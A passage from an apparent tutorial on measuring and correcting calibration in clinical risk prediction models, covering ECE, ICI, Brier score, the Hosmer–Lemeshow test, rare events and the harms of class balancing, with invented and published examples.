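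Jiang and colleagues do not give the largest probability in the figure's caption, but another of their results suggests a limit on how much dividing by it could have changed the 2022 curve. They sampled 100 readmissions that the model had correctly predicted in 2022. The planned ones had a mean predicted probability of 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 27.3 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one probability was about 91% or higher. If those were the model's original probabilities, dividing by the largest one raised the plotted values by at most a tenth, for example from 20% to 22%. The 2022 curve was therefore probably close to one drawn from the original risks. No similar check is available for the curve based on the 53,916 notes.

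The method is still a poor one to copy because the largest probability belongs to a single patient and differs between samples. The same original risk can therefore appear at different places on the two published curves. scikit-learn used to offer a similar option that rescaled the scores so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. Its developers deprecated it in version 1.1 and recommend using proper probabilities instead.

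A hospital that wants to rescale a model's scores should treat the rescaling as a correction. It should set the divisor using the calibration half, apply it unchanged to the assessment half, and plot the rescaled risks only if doctors will see those same numbers.

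## Measuring calibration error in numbers

Two people can look at the same calibration curve and disagree about how good it is. Numerical measures are easier to report and compare, but each leaves out part of what the curve shows. The table below gives the usual measures for the 1,000 patients in the assessment half of the smaller invented hospital, before and after logistic recalibration. For simplicity, each patient's predicted risk is the mean for their group of 200.

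| Measure | Ideal value | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| ICI | 0 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| Brier score | Lower is better | 0.104 | 0.098 |
| Log loss | Lower is better | 0.346 | 0.332 |

### The total and the spread

With y as the outcome (1 or 0) and p as the predicted risk,

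O:E ratio = Σy / Σp

The uncorrected model predicted 160 readmissions and 118 occurred, so the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions is 0.74. The corrected model predicted 120, which gives a ratio of 0.98. For an approximate 95% confidence interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the ratio by exp(1.96 × √((1 − r)/O)), where r is the event rate and O is the number of events. With 118 events, this factor is 1.18. The interval is 0.62 to 0.87 before the correction and 0.83 to 1.16 after it, so the corrected total could still be wrong by about 15% in either direction.

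The ratio compares only totals, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did in the heart attack model.

To get the calibration intercept and slope, the analyst fits the two regressions used for the intercept-only correction and logistic recalibration to the assessment half. The invented model's slope is 0.66 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.84), and the interval excludes 1. After the correction, the slope is 0.98 (0.72 to 1.24), so the corrected risks could still be somewhat too extreme or could now be too modest.

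Together the intercept and slope describe a straight line on the logit scale, so they miss any bend in the true curve. For example, in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, Ebrahim (2026) built a model of 30-day readmission on half of 69,987 patients with diabetes at 130 US hospitals and tested it on the other 34,994. The slope was 0.85, which suggests risks that are slightly too extreme. But across ten groups ordered from lowest to highest risk, the model overestimated risk in the second and tenth and underestimated it by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points in the third, fifth, sixth and ninth.

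### The average gap between predicted and observed risk

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in a grouped calibration plot, with each group weighted by its share of the patients:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |observed proportion in group g − mean predicted risk in group g|

Before the correction, the five gaps in the assessment half of the invented data are 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4 and 17.5 percentage points. Their average, the expected calibration error (ECE), is 5.0 points, or 0.050. After the correction, the gaps are 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6 points, and the ECE is 0.0096.

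ECE is an average, so it does not show which groups have the largest errors. The top group alone contributes 3.5 of the 5.0 points, but a 5-point error in every group would also give an ECE of 0.050. ECE also does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, because the formula drops the sign of each gap.

A simulation by Van Calster and colleagues shows that models with almost the same ECE can differ in clinical usefulness. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients with an event rate of 30.4% and compared the true risks with distorted versions. One version overestimated the risks (O:E 0.68) and another underestimated them (O:E 1.94), with average ECEs of 0.145 and 0.148. At a 10% decision threshold, the net benefit was 0.229 with the overestimated risks, 0.210 with the underestimated risks and 0.231 with the true risks. Treating everyone would give about 0.227, so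 the model that underestimated risk was worse than treating everyone without a model, while the one that overestimated it was still slightly useful.

The ECE also barely reflects errors that differ between patients with the same predicted risk. In another version, the researchers randomly added 4 percentage points to the risks of about half the patients and subtracted 4 from the rest, except for risks near 0 and 100%. The ECE rose from 0.033 to 0.036.

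### Why a perfect model has an ECE above zero

The true risks in that simulation were perfectly calibrated by construction, yet their average ECE was 0.033 because the formula takes absolute values. Even if a group's true risk is exactly 15%, the observed proportion in 200 patients will usually be a little above or below 15%. Both deviations count as positive gaps, so they add up instead of cancelling. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains the bias this way, and *V-ECE* (2026) also warns that the ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

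The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Chance gives an observed proportion a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n_g), and the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times the standard error. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an average ECE of roughly

0.8 × the average over equal groups of √(p(1 − p)/n_g)

For the five corrected risks in the invented example, the standard errors are 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.1 percentage points. Their average is 2.1, and 0.8 times that is 1.7, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.017. Its ECE would fall between about 0.007 and 0.03 in 95% of samples. The corrected model's ECE of 0.0096 is within this range, so it is no evidence of remaining error. It is also below the average, but a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.0096 or less about one time in ten. The uncorrected model's ECE of 0.050 is far above the range.

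Using more groups increases the bias. With the same 1,000 patients, a perfectly calibrated model's ECE would average about 0.024 with ten groups and 0.034 with twenty. Using fewer groups reduces the bias but hides real errors. With all the patients in one group, the uncorrected model's ECE would be 0.042, which is only the difference between the average predicted risk of 16% and the event rate of 11.8%.

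Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, give a general proof that grouping can only lower the measured error, while sampling noise raises it on average. The ECE can therefore be above or below the true error. They find that the best number of groups grows with the cube root of the number of patients, but it also depends on how sharply the curve bends, so this rule is only a rough guide.

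The bias shrinks as the true error grows, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports this for every measure it tested. In the invented top group, the gap of 17.5 points is so much larger than its standard error of about 3 that chance is very unlikely to reverse its sign, so upward and downward deviations cancel almost completely. Subtracting 0.017 from 0.050 would therefore overcorrect.

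Debiased versions of calibration error subtract an estimate of the noise in each group. For the squared error, the analyst subtracts o(1 − o)/(n_g − 1) from each squared gap, where o is the observed proportion and n_g is the number of patients in the group, and averages the results. In the invented example, the average squared gap is 0.00011 and the average noise term is 0.00049, so the corrected error is negative. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that this can happen in small samples. A negative value means that the gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

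Simulation is often simpler. The analyst draws an outcome for each patient with probability equal to the corrected risk, calculates the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. The results show what ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated model with the same patients and groups, and that figure should always accompany a reported ECE. An ECE of 0.02 in one hospital and 0.04 in another may therefore reflect only a difference in the number of patients.

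### The integrated calibration index and its relatives

The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces the groups with a smoothed calibration curve. If s is the height of the curve at a patient's predicted risk p,

ICI = Σ|s − p| / n

The ICI counts every patient once, so it gives most weight to the parts of the curve where most patients are. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* also defines E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the absolute differences that the ICI averages. Emax is the largest difference. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* reports the ICI, E90 and Emax. That study also evaluated the suicide tool with every risk above 5% counted as 5%, because doctors using its online calculator never see a higher number.

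E50, E90 and Emax are useful alongside the ICI because miscalibration is often concentrated in a minority of patients. In the assessment half of the invented data, with the fitted logistic recalibration as the smoothed curve, the uncorrected model has an ICI of 0.050, an E50 of 0.012 and an E90 of 0.167. The predicted risk is wrong by about 1 percentage point for the typical patient and by about 17 for at least one patient in ten. Emax is also 0.167 here, but in real data it often comes from the end of the curve, where one or two patients can determine the shape.

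The ICI depends on the choice of smoother, just as the ECE depends on how patients are grouped. In the invented example, the ICI after correction is 0.002 and the ECE is 0.010. The ICI is lower because the smoother is a straight line on the logit scale, which misses the small chance deviations in the five groups and would also miss a real bend. A loess curve would pick up more of both. In Ebrahim's diabetes data, the E90 was only 0.008 although five of the ten risk groups were off by at least 1 percentage point, so the smoother probably flattened some real errors.

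Smoothing does not remove the upward bias. The true risks in the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues had an average ICI of 0.021.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and the log loss compare each prediction directly with the patient's outcome:

Brier score = Σ(p − y)² / n

Log loss = −Σ[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] / n

The Brier score and log loss don't require grouping patients or fitting a smooth curve, and on average no other predictions score better than the true risks. But both scores measure calibration and discrimination together, so a single value doesn't show which one is at fault.

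For patients in groups that share a predicted risk, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = average of o(1 − o) + average of (p − o)²

The first part depends only on how well the model sorts patients into groups with different event rates. It is smallest when the observed proportions in those groups are near 0 or 100%. The second part is the squared calibration error. In the assessment half of the invented data, the first part is 0.0975 both before and after the correction because the groups contain the same patients. The second part falls from 0.0065 to 0.0001.

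A Brier score means little without the event rate. A model that predicts the event rate r for every patient has a Brier score of r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at an event rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. The score at 1% looks excellent even though the model cannot tell any two patients apart. The 2024 preprint by Van Calster and colleagues misprints the 1% value as 0.09, which is the value at 10%.

The scaled Brier score corrects for this:

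Scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (r(1 − r))

The scaled Brier score is 0 for a model that gives everyone the event rate and 1 for a model that predicts every outcome correctly with certainty. In the invented assessment half, giving everyone the event rate r yields a Brier score of r(1 − r) = 0.1041. The uncorrected model's Brier score is 0.1040, so its scaled score is 0.001. Its calibration errors cancel almost all of the gain from ranking patients. After the correction, the scaled score is 0.06.

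Compared with predicting the event rate for every patient, the uncorrected model does better on log loss (0.346 against 0.363) than on the Brier score. The log loss penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. A patient who has the event adds 4.6 to the sum if the predicted risk was 1%, and 6.9 if it was 0.1%. The Brier score penalties for these two predictions are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998). Both scores are most useful for comparing models or corrections on the same patients.

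### The ovarian tumour model before and after recalibration

The ADNEX validation applied these measures to 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The model's builders had used data from 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues fitted a logistic recalibration on the 894 women and calculated every measure on the same women. The numbers in brackets are 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples, each made by randomly drawing 894 women from this group with replacement.

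| Measure | Original risks | Recalibrated risks |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.05) |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.13) |
| ECE | 0.091 (0.072 to 0.117) | 0.017 (0.019 to 0.050) |
| ICI | 0.094 (0.074 to 0.118) | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.038) |
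| Brier score | 0.133 (0.118 to 0.147) | 0.118 (0.106 to 0.131) |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.53) | 0.53 (0.48 to 0.58) |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |

There were 23% more cancers than the original model predicted. The intercept of 0.81 means that the odds of cancer were on average 2.2 times the predicted odds.

After recalibration, the O:E ratio, intercept and slope are perfect by construction. That is fine in a paper that uses the dataset to teach the measures, but the right-hand column does not show how well the corrected model would perform in new women. The fall in ICI from 0.094 to 0.014 is probably also somewhat larger than it would be in new women.

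The recalibrated ECE of 0.017 lies outside its bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.050 because the ECE is biased upward. Each bootstrap sample adds more chance variation to that already in the data, and both raise the ECE as if they were miscalibration. Bootstrap percentiles therefore don't give a reliable interval for a small ECE when used directly.

The log loss also improved, from 370 to 337 in total, or from 0.414 to 0.377 per woman. The preprint's table lists the second total as 377, which is inconsistent with its log likelihood of −337.

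Recalibration changed many decisions but hardly changed the net benefit. At a 10% threshold, the original model classified 578 women as high risk and the recalibrated model about 696. The recalibrated model found 13 more cancers but also led to 105 more extensive operations on benign tumours, or about eight for each extra cancer. Using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine such operations to find one more cancer, so recalibration was slightly beneficial.

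Classification accuracy, the share of women the model put on the correct side of the threshold, fell from 79% to 69%. An analyst who judged by accuracy would have rejected the correction, because accuracy counts all errors equally, while a 10% threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false positive.

### Why the Hosmer–Lemeshow test is out of favour

For decades, medical papers checked calibration with a test that the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published in 1980. It sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and adds up the squared differences between observed and expected events:

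H = Σ (O_g − E_g)² / (n_g × p_g × (1 − p_g))

The analyst compares H with a chi-squared distribution to get a p value, the probability of differences at least this large if the model were perfectly calibrated. The degrees of freedom equal the number of groups for held-out patients, and the number of groups minus two for the patients used to build the model. Some software always subtracts two, which is wrong for held-out data.

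In the invented assessment half, H is 28.7 before the correction (p = 0.00003) and 1.0 after it (p = 0.96). The test gives the right answer here, but only because 1,000 patients happens to be a suitable number for an error of this size. If the observed proportions stayed the same, H would grow in proportion to the number of patients.

| Patients | p value, uncorrected risks | p value, corrected risks |
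|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | Above 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | Below 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 |

With 100 patients, the test passes a model that predicts a 43% risk for its top group when 25.5% come back, but with 100,000 patients it rejects a model whose average error is 1 percentage point. Every test of perfect calibration has this problem, because no model is exactly right and a large enough sample will reveal any difference.

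*Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure*, from 2026, cites p values of 0.68 and 0.52 as support for good calibration. But the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal was 0.128 in the training patients and 0.113 in the validation patients, and an error of 11 percentage points could matter to someone near a decision threshold. The paper also reports a slope of 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 in its validation patients. A model almost never has those values in new patients, so the researchers had probably refitted the model, or fitted a correction, to the validation patients.

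*Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* analyses 5.9 million hospital records, in which 1.25% of patients died. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test suggested poor calibration, and the researchers correctly pointed out that it often does in very large samples. But their model also substantially overestimated deaths among patients with a predicted risk below 0.5%. A sample this large is a reason to check calibration within risk groups, rather than to dismiss the test result.

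The p value also depends on the number of groups. In the half of the diabetes data that Ebrahim used to build his model, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected the model with ten groups (p = 0.041) but not with twenty or more (p between 0.10 and 0.50). This dependence makes it easy to explain away an unwelcome result. In *Development and internal validation of a prediction model*, a 2026 study of kidney injury in sepsis, the test gave p = 0.11 in the training patients and p = 0.002 in the validation patients. The researchers attributed the second result to the test's sensitivity to sample size and grouping, and judged from the calibration curve that the model was adequately calibrated.

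The test does not show the size or direction of the calibration error. *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, a study of Scottish intensive care units, therefore added a regression on the logit of predicted risk.

In the simulations of *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected perfectly calibrated predictions 5% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%, so false alarms are not its main fault.

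### Tests that replace it

The Cox test checks whether the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 at the same time. The analyst fits the recalibration regression, measures how much it improves the log likelihood over the original risks, and compares twice that improvement with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. In the invented assessment half, this statistic is about 29 before the correction (p below 0.000001) and about 0.1 after it. The test doesn't require grouping patients, and the regression estimates the intercept and slope, but the test can also miss miscalibration when the curve bends.

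The GiViTI test, named after an Italian network of intensive care units, accompanies the calibration belt. It fits a polynomial in the logit of predicted risk instead of a straight line and tests whether the fitted curve differs from the diagonal, so it can detect bends. *Calibration Belt for Quality-of-Care Assessment Based on Dichotomous Outcomes* introduced the belt and applied it to 194 patients from one unit and 2,644 from 103 units, because the method has to work for both a single hospital and a whole country.

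EDGE, which Ebrahim proposed in 2026, keeps the groups but uses them differently. It works as follows for held-out patients:

1. Sort the patients by predicted risk and cut them into equal groups.
2. In each group, divide the difference between observed and expected events by its standard error.
3. Fit four simple shapes to these values: a constant shift, a tilt, a bend and a double bend.
4. Test whether the fitted shapes are larger than chance would produce.

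EDGE uses four shapes however many groups there are, so adding groups does not weaken the test. In the diabetes data, it rejected the model at every number of groups from 10 to 2,000. It can miss errors that do not resemble those shapes, such as a curve that crosses the diagonal twice.

Ebrahim argues for EDGE mainly because data errors affect it less than they affect the Cox and GiViTI tests. A wrongly entered value can give a patient an extreme predicted risk, and a few such patients can make a test reject a sound model. In simulations of new patients, he reversed the sign of one predictor in 10 of every 1,000 records and left the model otherwise correct. The Cox test then rejected the model 16% of the time, the GiViTI test 35%, and EDGE with ten groups 8%. On clean data, these three tests detected calibration errors about equally often, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detected them less often.

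In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) build a calibration test from a debiased version of the squared ECE. They calculate it for several numbers of groups and compare each result with the values a perfectly calibrated model would give. They argue that researchers should run such a test before claiming better calibration from a lower ECE.

Sample size affects all of these tests. In the 34,994 diabetes patients, the Cox, GiViTI and EDGE tests all rejected a model with an ICI of 0.007, an average error of 0.7 percentage points. An error that small would change few decisions, although patients with a predicted risk of 7% to 11% had a true risk up to 1.5 points higher, which could matter at a threshold of 10%. A test can show that an error is probably not due to chance, but judging whether the error matters requires the calibration curve and the decision threshold.

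### What to report

The most detailed guidance comes from STRATOS, an international initiative of statisticians who write advice on analysing observational studies. In the final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues judge 32 measures by two standards.

The first standard is that a measure should be proper, which means that on average no wrong set of risks can score better than the true ones. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the proportion of patients classified as high-risk who have the event, is not proper. In the simulation with an event rate of 30.4%, the true risks had an F1 of 0.500 at a 10% threshold. Dividing the risks below the event rate by ten and moving the others towards 100% raised the F1 to 0.563 but lowered the net benefit from 0.231 to 0.183.

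The second standard is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly weigh the harms of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures meet both standards, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score meets neither.

The guidance lists four items as essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit or a similar measure, and a plot of the predicted risks by outcome. A decision curve shows net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds. The O:E ratio, calibration intercept, calibration slope, ECE and ICI meet both standards, but the guidance lists them as optional because each gives only a partial view of calibration. It describes the Hosmer–Lemeshow test as outdated.

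An analyst with a few hundred events can report slightly more than this minimum with little extra work. The O:E ratio and slope, with their intervals, belong beside the calibration plot because they show the direction of the error and readers can compare them between studies. The ECE or ICI is worth adding only if the report also gives the number of groups (for the ECE) or the smoother (for the ICI), and the average value a perfectly calibrated model would have in the same patients. A p value adds little to these measures.

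## When the event is rare

In a third invented hospital, a model predicts cardiac arrest on the ward. The hospital has held-out data on 10,000 admissions, one per patient, and 100 of these patients (1%) had an arrest. The managers want to offer continuous monitoring to patients with a risk of 10% or more. The small number of arrests limits what the analysts can learn from this sample, despite its size.

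### Counting events

Sadatsafavi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the logarithm of the O:E ratio as (1 − r)/O, where r is the event rate and O is the number of events. This variance determines the width of the ratio's 95% interval. When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so the width depends almost entirely on the number of events.

With 10,000 admissions and 100 arrests, the interval around a ratio of 1 is 0.82 to 1.22. With 5,000 admissions and 50 arrests, it is 0.76 to 1.32. A hospital with 500 patients and an event rate of 20% also has 100 events, and its interval is 0.84 to 1.19, slightly narrower than the one from 10,000 admissions.

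The number of events also limits how precisely the calibration slope can be estimated. For a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% interval for the slope is roughly 0.8 to 1.2 with 100 events and 0.7 to 1.3 with 50.

Decisions depend on even fewer events, because only some of the arrests occur in patients above the threshold. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients had a predicted risk of at least 10%, and 10 of them had an arrest. The 95% interval for their risk is 5.5% to 17.4%. By Hoessly's condition, the model is better than monitoring no one only if this risk exceeds the 10% threshold, and the interval includes values above and below 10%. Halving the interval's width would take about 400 patients above the threshold, or 40,000 admissions.

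### Absolute and relative error

The table compares the invented model's predictions with the outcomes in four bands of predicted risk.

| Mean predicted risk | Patients | Arrests expected | Arrests observed | Observed proportion | O:E ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 30 | 15 | 0.25% | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.83) |
| 1.5% | 3,000 | 45 | 35 | 1.2% | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.08) |
| 5% | 900 | 45 | 40 | 4.4% | 0.89 (0.66 to 1.20) |
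| 20% | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 0.50 (0.28 to 0.90) |
| All | 10,000 | 140 | 100 | 1% | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.87) |

The ECE over these bands is 0.004, less than half the 0.010 of the corrected model in the smaller invented hospital, but the error is larger relative to the event rate. An average error of 0.4 percentage points is 40% of an event rate of 1%, while the smaller hospital's error was 8% of its event rate of 11.8%. The rare-event model predicts 40 arrests too many for every 100 that occur, and it predicts twice the actual risk for the patients it would select for monitoring. Those patients add only 0.001 to the ECE because there are so few of them.

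The ECE cannot be large when nearly every risk is close to zero. Even a model that gave everyone a risk of 0% would have an ECE of 0.01 here. The Brier score has the same weakness. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated data with an event rate of 2%. Their best models had a Brier score of 0.02, and they note that predicting a risk of 0 for every patient would score the same.

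Dividing the ECE by the event rate makes results easier to compare and can reverse a ranking. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested models on five public datasets. The average ECE was 0.008 on a dataset with an event rate of 1.4%, and 0.108 on a diabetes dataset with an event rate of 35%. The ECE was 57% of the event rate in the first dataset and 31% in the second. Chance variation inflates both percentages, but probably inflates the first more, since that dataset has only 34 events.

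A large relative error matters only if it affects how the prediction is used. Reporting a 0.5% risk as 0.25% changes no decision made at a 10% threshold, but it could matter to a patient who asks about their risk, or to a manager who plans staffing around the expected number of arrests.

### Plotting low risks

On a calibration plot ten centimetres square, the points for the two lowest bands, which contain 9,000 hypothetical patients, would lie within two millimetres of the bottom-left corner. The model could predict twice the true risk for these patients and the points would still appear to be on the diagonal.

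Equal-width groups make this worse. With ten groups, 9,900 of the 10,000 patients would fall in the first if every patient in the 5% band had a risk below 10%. The other nine groups would hold only 100 patients in total, and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that sparsely populated groups can make the diagram misleading.

Ten groups of equal size would also work badly, because the six lowest groups would have 15 arrests in total, and some might have none. Bands that each contain enough events are better, even if their numbers of patients differ widely.

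Three displays show more than the standard plot:

- An enlarged plot, for example from 0 to 25% on both axes, shows whether the risks are right near the threshold.
- A plot with logit scales on both axes spreads out the low risks. Predicted risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10% are almost equally far apart, and an error that halves a low risk moves the curve by about the same distance anywhere on the plot.
- A table or plot of the O:E ratio in each risk band, with intervals, shows relative errors directly.

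A group without events has no position on the logit plot, so the analyst has to merge it with a neighbouring group. The plot also makes errors at very low risks look as important as errors near the threshold. Marking the threshold helps readers judge which errors affect decisions.

### Isotonic regression with few events

When events are rare, isotonic regression can assign a risk of exactly zero to a large group of patients: everyone whose predicted risk is lower than that of the lowest-scored patient who had an event. Suppose the hypothetical hospital fits the correction on 5,000 patients with 50 arrests, and one patient in 400 in the lowest risk band has an arrest. If the risk is about the same throughout that band, about 400 patients on average will rank below the first arrest and get a risk of zero.

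None of those 400 patients, who make up 8% of the calibration half, had an event, so they all get a predicted risk of 0%. Their true risk could plausibly be as high as about 0.75%. Among the next 10,000 admissions, about 800 patients would be told their risk was zero, and about two of them would have an arrest.

Giving 8% of patients a risk of 0% instead of 0.25% adds only 0.0002 to the ECE, but the log loss becomes infinite as soon as one of these patients has an event, unless the software replaces zeros with a small positive number.

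The steps above zero are also unreliable. Each contains at least one arrest, so with 50 arrests there can be at most 50 steps. The true risk in a step with five arrests could be less than half or more than twice the estimate. There is at least a one in ten chance that the patient with the highest predicted risk had an arrest, which would put the top step at 100%.

Logistic recalibration avoids these steps because it uses all 50 arrests to estimate two numbers. An analyst who still needs isotonic regression can merge neighbouring steps until each has at least ten events. This removes the zeros but leaves each step with a wide margin of error.

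### How balancing the classes inflates risks

At an event rate of 1%, a model that predicts no event for anyone classifies 99% of patients correctly. Many model builders see this as a fault of the data and balance the classes (patients with and without the event) before they train the model, usually to equal numbers. They mostly use one of three methods:

- Random undersampling discards randomly chosen patients without the event.
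- Random oversampling duplicates randomly chosen patients with the event.
- SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new patients with the event. It takes a real patient and a similar one who also had the event, and creates a patient with values in between.

A model trained on such data learns that half of all patients have the event, and its predicted risks reflect this.

If the resampling is random, the analyst can calculate the correction. A patient's odds of the event are the odds in the whole dataset multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the patient's characteristics are among people with the event than among people without it. Random resampling changes the first factor and leaves the second alone, on average. Replacing the training odds with the true odds therefore undoes the inflation:

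corrected odds = model odds × (true odds of the event / training odds of the event)

For example, 10,000 patients with an event rate of 2% include 200 with the event and 9,800 without it. Undersampling keeps all 200 and one in 49 of the others. The odds of the event are then 1 in the training data but 1/49 in the full group, so the correction divides every patient's predicted odds by 49.

| Model's score after balanced training | Corrected risk at a true event rate of 2% |
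|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 2.0% |
| 0.845 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 15.5% |
| 0.99 | 66.9% |

A doctor who applied a 10% threshold to the uncorrected scores would treat patients with a true risk as low as 0.2%. At that risk, about 440 patients don't have the event for each one who does, whereas a doctor who chooses a 10% threshold is accepting at most nine.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the same formula in terms of the share of patients without the event who remain in the training data. On the logit scale, the formula subtracts a constant, here ln(49) or 3.89, so it corrects only the intercept, by an amount the analyst knows in advance.

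The same paper proves that Platt scaling on raw probabilities cannot correct even a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly, because the required correction is a straight line on the logit scale. This method can work when the model has a particular S-shaped error that pulls its predictions towards 50%. For models whose error is unknown, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the logits. They simulated event rates from 0.2% to 11% and used at least 100,000 patients to fit each correction, so even the rarest event occurred about 220 times. Few hospitals have that many events to fit such a curve.

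In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) tested a similar calculated correction on simulated data and on patients from the International Stroke Trial. The models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated. The correction generally improved their calibration without changing the AUROC.

The formula depends on the true event rate in the hospital that will use the model. If analysts enter 2% and the rate is really 1%, most corrected risks will be about twice as high as they should be. Analysts must also leave the calibration and assessment halves at their natural event rate, because a balanced assessment half would make the inflated scores look right.

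### What balancing does in simulations

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested balancing with logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios with training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors and event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times and assessed the models on 100,000 new patients at the natural event rate.

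Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Models trained on the original data had median calibration intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, the median intercepts were −0.7 or lower at an event rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. These values are close to the shifts the formula predicts, which are the logits of the three event rates (−0.85, −2.20 and −4.60).

Refitting the intercept on the original training data brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, with one exception. Ordinary logistic regression failed when there were 24 predictors and about 25 events, because undersampling left only about 50 patients to train on. Refitting the intercept could not correct the slope, which was below 1 after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after oversampling.

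The same researchers built models of ovarian cancer on 2,695 premenopausal women, 518 of whom had a malignant tumour, and tested them on another 674. All the models had an AUROC of 0.79 or 0.80. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with balancing. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating no one would have been better.

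Balancing appeared to improve only the share of cancers found at a cut-off of 50%, which was about 70% or more for the balanced models and 31% for the model trained on the original data. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 19.2%, the share of training patients with cancer, had much the same effect, and its predicted risks remained correct.

Carriero and colleagues extended the test to six kinds of model, including random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees. In 18 scenarios with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, models trained on the original data were on average at least as well calibrated as those trained on balanced data. Recalibration did not always fix the models trained on balanced data. The researchers refitted only the intercept, which left the slopes unchanged, and they did this on the same patients they used for assessment, so a perfect intercept afterwards is not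 evidence that recalibration worked.

They also found some exceptions, in which undersampling followed by recalibration slightly improved some support vector machines and random forests. At an event rate of 2%, even the models trained on the original data had calibration curves that varied widely between simulated datasets. In the main scenario, each training set had 1,797 patients but only about 36 events, and balancing the data cannot add information about more events.

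### The 2026 study of clinical models

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, made the same comparison with real data. They used ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the builders of several published models to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data, and retrained other models themselves. Each model had four versions, one trained on the original data and three trained on data with equal numbers of patients with and without the event, balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They assessed every version on held-out data with the natural event rate.

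The typical AUROC changed by −0.002 after oversampling, −0.004 after undersampling and −0.01 after SMOTE. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, a large increase given that many of the original scores were below 0.1.

The calibration intercepts show how much each method inflated the risks. The third column below is the logit of the event rate, which is the intercept the formula predicts after balanced training.

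| Model | Event rate | Predicted intercept | Original data | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
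| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

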